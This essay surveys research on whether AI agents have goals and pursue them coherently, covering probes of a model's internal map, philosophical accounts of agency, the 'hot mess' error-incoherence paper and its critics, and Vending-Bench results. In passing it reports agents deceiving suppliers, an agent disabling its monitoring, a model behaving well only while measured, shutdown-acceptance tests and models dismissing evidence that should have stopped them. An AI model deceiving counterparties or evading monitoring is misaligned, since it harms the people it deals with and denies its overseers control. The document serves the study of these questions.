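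### Looking inside the model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests whether a model can be distracted from a goal and looks for that goal inside the model. The researchers gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map and asked it to move one square at a time to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, the model no longer needed the key but still picked it up in 17 per cent of attempts. Given two equally short routes, it collected the useless key about two thirds of the time.

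The researchers suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the key is like a lever that a rat keeps pressing after it no longer values the food. The model still reached the goal in nearly all attempts without a door, so the distraction is not evidence that it had no goal.

The researchers recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the map. They then trained a *probe*, a small separate program, to identify what was in each square from these numbers. It was right about 70 per cent of the time. On average, it located both the model and the goal to within two squares, but it was poor at finding walls. A simpler probe was right only 39 per cent of the time on one size of map, which suggests that the model stores the information in a complicated form.

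The team could then check whether the model's wrong moves would have been right on the map that the probe had recovered. About 58 per cent of them were. The model may have been heading for the goal using a slightly inaccurate map. However, there are only four directions, and several may be good at once, so a move that is wrong on one map will often be right on a slightly different one by chance.

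A model can record where the goal square is without having the goal of getting there. The record could be like Anscombe's inventory, which describes the shopping but is not an instruction to buy it. Signs of a plan would be better evidence, and the researchers found some. After the model had finished reasoning, another probe could predict its next move 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Before the reasoning, the probe predicted the next five moves correctly in 7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent expected by chance.

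To find out whether the model uses the information that the probes can read, the team replaced some of its activations with ones from a map on which the goal or the model was somewhere else. Changing a single layer at the places where they had read the information did not change the model's choices. The choices shifted only when the team changed every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. So the probes show that the model contains information about the goal, but not yet that this information steers the model, as a represented goal would.

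### Does it matter how the system learned?

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, thinks we should look at a system's past. He starts from Dretske's requirement that an agent's responses come from learning, but thinks this is too easy to meet. AlexNet, a program that labels photographs, learned to produce the label "panda" because certain internal patterns correlate with pictures of pandas. It meets Dretske's conditions, but it isn't pursuing anything.

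AlexNet learned by *supervised learning*, in which the program gives an answer and then receives the correct one. Its answer doesn't affect which picture comes next. In *reinforcement learning*, the program receives only a reward, and its action affects what situation it faces next. To do well, it often has to give up an immediate reward for a better position.

Butlin argues that a system is an agent with goals if it learned its behaviour through a process that is sensitive to *instrumental* value, the value an action has because of what it makes possible. Suppose a program can go left and earn 1 point, or go right and earn nothing but enter a room where it can earn 10. Q-learning, a common learning method, stores a value for each action and moves it towards the immediate reward plus a fraction of the best value available in the next situation. If the fraction is 0.9 and the program has already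 learned that the room is worth 10, the value of going right moves towards 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Going left is worth less, so the program starts going right because of the reward that this makes possible.

Under this definition, a program trained by supervised learning to copy a reinforcement learner's moves is not an agent, even if the two play identically. The original remains an agent after it stops learning, because its past still explains what it does. A program that only learns which of several levers gives the most reward is not generally an agent either, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next. The two-number program that passed the devaluation test would probably not count as an agent for the same reason, whereas a Q-learning program does, even though it would fail that test.

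| System | Predictive measure | Adaptation test | Butlin's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Can get the top score | Fails, unless we include its designers | Not an agent |
| Reinforcement learner that has stopped learning | High if it performs well | Fails, unless we include its training | Agent |
| Supervised copy of that learner | Just as high | Fails | Not an agent |
| Reinforcement learner that is still learning | High once it performs well | Passes | Agent, increasingly so as it learns |
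| Route planner with a map from its programmer | High if the map is accurate | Probably passes, if someone updates the map | Not an agent, because it does not learn |

By Butlin's criteria, a language model that has only learned to predict the next word is not an agent, because its outputs did not affect its later inputs during training. He was writing in 2022, and developers now also use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks with many steps, where an early action changes what the model sees later. Those models seem to be agents by the same criteria.

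Whether a system's past should matter this much depends on why we are asking. To predict what the copy will do, we don't need to know that it learned from examples, because it will make the same moves as the original until it meets something new. Its history is more relevant if we want to know whether it can fail by its own standards and not just by ours. Butlin thinks learning can explain what a whole system is aiming at, much as natural selection explains what a heart is for.

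He later made the stronger claim that model-based reinforcement learners act for reasons, because these programs look ahead using facts that count in favour of an action. Dung replies in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that this is only the kind of control psychologists already find in goal-directed rats. Dung suggests that acting for a reason in the full sense may also require a system to recognise its reasons as reasons, reflect on them, and endorse or reject them.

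The disagreement between Dung and Butlin affects where any minimum level of intelligence lies. Dung treats agency as having five dimensions and thinks that even bacteria have a little goal-directedness. But planning and acting for reasons take a fair amount of intelligence even in their simplest forms. Butlin's conditions are much easier to meet, since a table of numbers and a rule for updating them can be enough.

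### Can anyone measure goals objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can tell whether an AI system has a goal. They think a measurement of goal-directedness shows only how well a system fits the model someone chose to describe it.

In some of their examples, behaviour can't be used to tell whether a system has a goal. If a mouse searches a maze that contains no cheese, its search looks the same as aimless wandering. If we replace the mouse with a stone, which cannot move, staying still is the best it could do to get cheese. And if a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, moving at random works as well as any other strategy for reaching the black hole.

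MacDermott and colleagues have a reasonable answer to these problems. They proved that a system always scores 0 for a goal it cannot affect, and they say that a lack of evidence for a goal does not show that the system lacks the goal. For example, to find out whether the mouse wants cheese, we should put some in the maze. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such technical problems could be fixed, and that comparing what a system does with what it is able to do, as Everitt's team does, might help.

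Their objection about detail is harder to answer. Suppose a mouse reliably runs to a piece of cheese. It may want that piece, or any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Perhaps it would run just as fast for mozzarella, or for cheese it couldn't eat until tomorrow. We can always describe the goal more precisely, and the behaviour we have seen will fit many of the descriptions equally well.

Experiments can rule out some of the goals that might explain a behavior. The mice that had drunk all the chocolate they wanted, but would still work for vanilla, were not simply thirsty. Each experiment leaves finer distinctions open, but the same is true of people. Someone who asks for coffee may never have considered whether they would accept it in a blue cup, yet we still think they want coffee. Goals might be real even if they have no exact boundaries.

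Goals are harder to measure in practice when other agents are involved. If two mice are after the same cheese, each one's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do, and that depends on what the other expects of it. Rajcic and Søgaard show that the simple causal models behind these measures cannot represent such a loop, and that the methods that can soon require too much computation. They note that this limit on measurement doesn't mean the goals are absent.

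They are no more hopeful about identifying a goal by looking inside the system. The same goal can take very different forms in different systems, and a mouse may be searching for cheese while representing only "something yellow". They also cite recordings from mouse brains which suggest that some cells track progress through a task rather than the goal itself, although a record of progress arguably contains some information about the goal.

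To show the difficulty, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's internal settings which task it had learned. The program did no better than guessing. But the networks had learned to sort points into groups through supervised learning, so on Butlin's account they had no goals to find. The program also had to read the networks' fixed settings, while the probes in the map experiment read a model's activity as it worked on a particular problem and did find information about where the model was going.

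The most general reply is that a measurement can depend on a choice of description without being a matter of opinion. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and high relative to the track, and both speeds are facts. Similarly, once we choose a possible goal, a set of actions and a range of situations, everyone who does the calculation correctly will get the same score. Dung, like Dennett, thinks the patterns that such descriptions pick out are objective. Rajcic and Søgaard could answer that the dispute is about the choice of description, since a developer worried about an AI system does not know which goal to test for.

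They would accept the measures as one tool among others if researchers were open about the assumptions behind them. But they would prefer to put AI agents into realistic simulations with other agents and observe what happens, without first deciding what goals any of them have. A simulation could show that an agent disables its monitoring whenever the monitoring slows it down. To predict whether the agent will do the same in a situation the simulation did not cover, however, the developers would have to form some view about what it was trying to achieve.

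## Do more capable systems pursue goals more consistently?

A system can have a goal and still pursue it badly, by dropping it halfway or undoing its own work. Many people who worry about advanced AI expect this to happen less as machines become more intelligent, so that a superintelligent machine with the wrong goal would pursue it relentlessly. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suspects that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, an idea he proposed in 2023 as the "hot mess theory". Humans, for example, are apparently the most intelligent animals, yet they keep changing their aims and sabotaging their own plans. Sohl-Dickstein tested the theory in a small survey.

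### Ranking organisms, people and companies

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, reports that entities ranked as more intelligent were also ranked as less coherent. This was true of living creatures, human organisations and AI models. Four people drew up lists totalling 60 organisms, well-known humans, institutions and AI models. Five scientists then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six other scientists ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein had not told the scientists his theory.

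He called the survey a pilot and its results suggestive. The scientists were few, had similar backgrounds, and all knew him. A bigger problem is that the six who judged coherence disagreed widely, while the five who judged intelligence mostly agreed. The coherence judges may have been answering different questions, because they were told to consider both how well a single fixed aim could explain an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. An entity can meet either criterion without the other. Someone with five unrelated hobbies has no single aim but may not be undermining any of them, and a person who breaks the same resolution every year has one clear aim but keeps defeating it.

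Simple animals may also look coherent only because we find their behavior easy to interpret. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that crows could be as coherent as sea anemones, but that we understand fewer of the things crows do. An anemone also has so few actions available that it can hardly act inconsistently. By this standard an oak tree would rank as highly coherent, even though it can't learn a new way to get water. The digger wasp would probably have ranked highly too, before Fabre showed that she would inspect her burrow again each time he moved her cricket.

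The trend among organisations could come from how people choose examples. An organisation that is neither clever nor well run seldom becomes famous, so people are unlikely to list it. Those that are listed tend to have at least one of the two qualities, and this alone can make the cleverer ones seem less well run.

Even if the trend is real, less coherent agents may still get more done. People are less coherent than amoebas, but they can kill millions of them by pouring bleach down a drain. Sohl-Dickstein supposes that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with an ability of 100 that applies half of it would then have an effectiveness of 50, compared with 9 for an agent with an ability of 10 that applies 90 per cent.

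### Two ways to be wrong

An archer whose sight is bent will miss to the left every time. An archer with shaky hands will miss in all directions. Statisticians call the consistent part of an error *bias* and the scattered part *variance*, and Hägele and colleagues used this distinction to replace the scientists' opinions with a measurement:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

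Suppose a model writes a program many times, and 60 per cent of its attempts pass a certain test. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

1. The average result is 0.6, which is 0.4 short of perfect, so bias² is 0.4² = 0.16.
2. The variance is the average squared distance between each attempt and 0.6, which is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.
3. The total error is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.4.
4. The error-incoherence is 0.24 / 0.4 = 0.6.

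A model that fails the test every time has no variance, so it scores 0.

For a single pass-or-fail test, the score equals the pass rate, so a model that improves from passing 10 per cent of the time to passing 60 per cent becomes *more* error-incoherent. With many tests, the score is roughly how often a model passes the tests that it fails at least some of the time. Two models that each pass half the time overall can therefore score differently. A model that always passes the same half of the tests and always fails the others scores 0, while a model that passes each test half the time scores 0.5.

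### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models, usually with at least 30 attempts at each task. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science or general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as whether the models would accept being shut down. Developers have since released far more capable models, so the results are better evidence about how the measure behaves than about how today's systems fail.

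The clearest finding is that error-incoherence rises as a model reasons longer or takes more actions. Models reason longer about hard questions, so difficulty could explain this. To check, the researchers split a model's attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors were much less consistent in the longer half.

When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two available answers on almost every attempt. The question is not typical, because the researchers chose it for how much the answers varied. Still, a model with a firm goal of staying switched on would presumably have settled on one answer.

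The results for model size are less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on questions of every difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, a trend the researchers call noisy. Two older families of models gave broadly similar results, except that Llama 3's errors did not become less consistent on the hardest general-knowledge questions. Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and the incoherence of errors as inconsistent.

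They also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks ended up closer to the bottom, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. The researchers take this to mean that a network learns the right objective before it learns to pursue it reliably over many steps.

Averaging several attempts reduces the scatter. In the software example, if we could average four independent attempts, the variance would fall from 0.24 to 0.06 while bias² stayed at 0.16, so the error-incoherence would drop from 0.6 to about 0.27. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions, the variance also fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged. An agent acting in the world usually can't do this, because actions such as sending an email can't be averaged.

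Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They make an important exception for goals that developers train into a model by mistake. The questions in these experiments had right answers, and the researchers do not think anyone had rewarded the models for the wrong thing. If training does reward the wrong thing, a more capable model may pursue it more consistently.

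### The perfectly coherent rock

Within days, a writer who goes by RobertM published the main criticism, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. RobertM points out that a rock counts as perfectly coherent, as does a broken model that gives the same answer to every question. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost never wrong, yet its error-incoherence is nearly 1. RobertM asks why that score should reassure anyone that the model will not pursue a harmful goal.

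Error-incoherence measures the share of error that comes from variance, not the total amount of error. If an old model has a bias² of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and its successor has a bias² of 0.02 and a variance of 0.06, error-incoherence triples from 0.25 to 0.75 even though both kinds of error have fallen. Most people would say the new model behaves more consistently.

RobertM also thinks the original paper and its publicity overstated the results on model size. In most of the experiments that compared sizes, larger models were about as coherent as smaller ones, or more coherent. The small networks in the bowl experiment went wrong because they couldn't follow the program, not because they pursued the wrong goal.

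Hägele and colleagues also argue that only a tiny share of possible systems act to optimise one fixed goal, so building one will take considerable effort. RobertM had an AI model write a reply, which was that systems that can write grammatical English are just as rare, yet training finds them easily. Companies are also making a considerable effort, because they want agents that can work on hard problems for a long time. But success at grammar does not show that training will work equally well for steady pursuit of a goal.

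One of the paper's researchers agreed in the comments that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The researcher said that the word "coherence" had caused much of the confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been more precise. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead. The researcher also mentioned two kinds of coherence that the experiments did not measure: how few errors a model makes and whether the errors within a single attempt fit together.

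Another commenter, David Johnston, defends the project. He thinks rocks are irrelevant because the paper is about high levels of capability. He argues that a model that was very good at planning but had the wrong goal should fail in the same direction each time. His example is a program that learned to run to the right in a video game instead of collecting a coin. Scattered failures would then be some evidence against a skilled planner with the wrong goal. RobertM answers that a deceptive model could behave well while anyone was measuring it, so its few visible errors might be scattered slips that reveal nothing about its real aim.

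*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* challenges the finding about longer reasoning. For many questions, a short argument may make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long one can make almost any answer look plausible. The scatter in answers would then come from the questions rather than the models. This could be true even when comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The researchers' own results also suggest that length is not the cause, because error-incoherence fell slightly when they set most of the models to reason for longer. Perhaps a model that reasons at length without being set to do so has already gone wrong.

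Scattered errors may also have more than one cause. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the single score combines at least three kinds of failure that need different remedies.

Neither scattered nor consistent errors show what a system is aiming at. An archer with shaky hands has the same target as an expert, and her scattered arrows show only that she lacks skill. Consistent errors need not come from a goal. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia has learned something false and isn't trying to promote Sydney.

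### Running a vending machine

Errors on exam questions are weak evidence of whether an agent can stick to a job. Backlund and Petersson designed *Vending-Bench* (2025) to test this with a simulated vending machine. The individual tasks, such as ordering stock or setting a price, are very simple, but the agent has to keep doing them for a long time. Performance often got worse as a run went on.

According to Steel.dev, which publishes summaries of tests for AI agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most of their runs. But every model had some runs that failed. Models misread delivery schedules, forgot what they had ordered, or fell into "meltdown" loops over side issues, from which they rarely recovered. They had unlimited external storage for notes, and the failures showed no clear link to how full their working memory was. So the models apparently had, or could have had,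 the information they needed but failed to use it properly.

Today's agents do much better on this test's successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, though the scores on the two tests are not directly comparable. The new test covers a full simulated year and, according to Epoch AI's page on it, adds difficulties such as hostile suppliers. Each model starts with $500. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515, and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. A model that regularly fell into a loop early in the year could hardly have earned this much, though an average can hide a bad run.

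Newer models do not always earn more. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than Opus 5. By one estimate, a good strategy could earn roughly $63,000, far more than any of the models did. These shortfalls may have little to do with how consistently the models pursue profit. An agent could want profit all year but be poor at working out which products to stock. *AutoVend* (2026) observes that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails.

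The agents' methods are more informative. All three newer models deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. These varied methods fit Nagel's idea of a goal-directed system, since bargaining, bluffing and keeping quiet were all ways to keep more money in the account.

Longer tasks do require steadier behaviour, but an agent can become steadier simply by making fewer slips. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and any slip ruins the job, it will complete a 100-step job 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it will succeed 90 per cent of the time. The second agent need not hold its goal more firmly than the first. Its rare failures could also be completely scattered, so it could do very well on long tasks and still have high error-incoherence.

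Running a real business is harder than running a simulated one. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models think up businesses and run them with real money. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each business, and that all 15 lost money. Astra came first with an average loss of $89, having spent little and sold nothing. Many human businesses also lose money in their first three days, so these losses are weak evidence of inconsistency. Ranking systems by their losses is also a poor measure of how well they pursue a goal, since a system that did nothing would presumably have lost nothing and come first.

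### Is any of this like the wasp?

Suppose we apply error-incoherence to the cricket test, treating each round as an attempt that the wasp passes if she pulls her prey straight into her burrow. Fabre's most famous wasp failed all forty times, so her error-incoherence is 0. The Peckhams' wasp failed seven times on her last day and then passed, so hers is 1/8. By this measure, Fabre's wasp is the more coherent of the two because she never broke her routine. That is a reasonable measure of how predictable her mistakes were, but it would be wrong to conclude that she had the firmer goal.

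The early agents' meltdowns look more like what people mean by sphexish behaviour. Like the wasp, an agent in a loop carries on with something that has stopped being useful. But the wasp's loop lasts only while someone keeps moving the cricket, and all of Brockmann's wasps that were still trying drew their prey in once it was back in its normal place. The agents apparently kept looping without an experimenter's interference, and they rarely recovered. Still, some of them ran the machine profitably most of the time, so a meltdown doesn't show that an agent had no goal during the rest of its runs, or that it lacked the ability to do the job.

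More capable systems can get stuck in a different way from the wasp. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found that capable models had continued with an assigned task while discounting evidence that should have made them reconsider. The wasp also keeps to the same behaviour after the world has changed, but if von Bülow is right, she has no internal state that could register that she has already inspected the burrow. The models had to take the evidence in before they could explain it away, so they are closer to von Bülow's person who reads ordinary rudeness as proof that everyone dislikes them. Intelligence may even make this mistake easier, because a more intelligent system can think of more reasons to carry on.

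To tell whether an agent is caught in a loop or pursuing its task too persistently, an experimenter could block its usual method and leave another one open, as with the mud wasp's damaged funnel. A looping agent should keep repeating the step that no longer works, while an overly persistent one should look for another way to finish the task.
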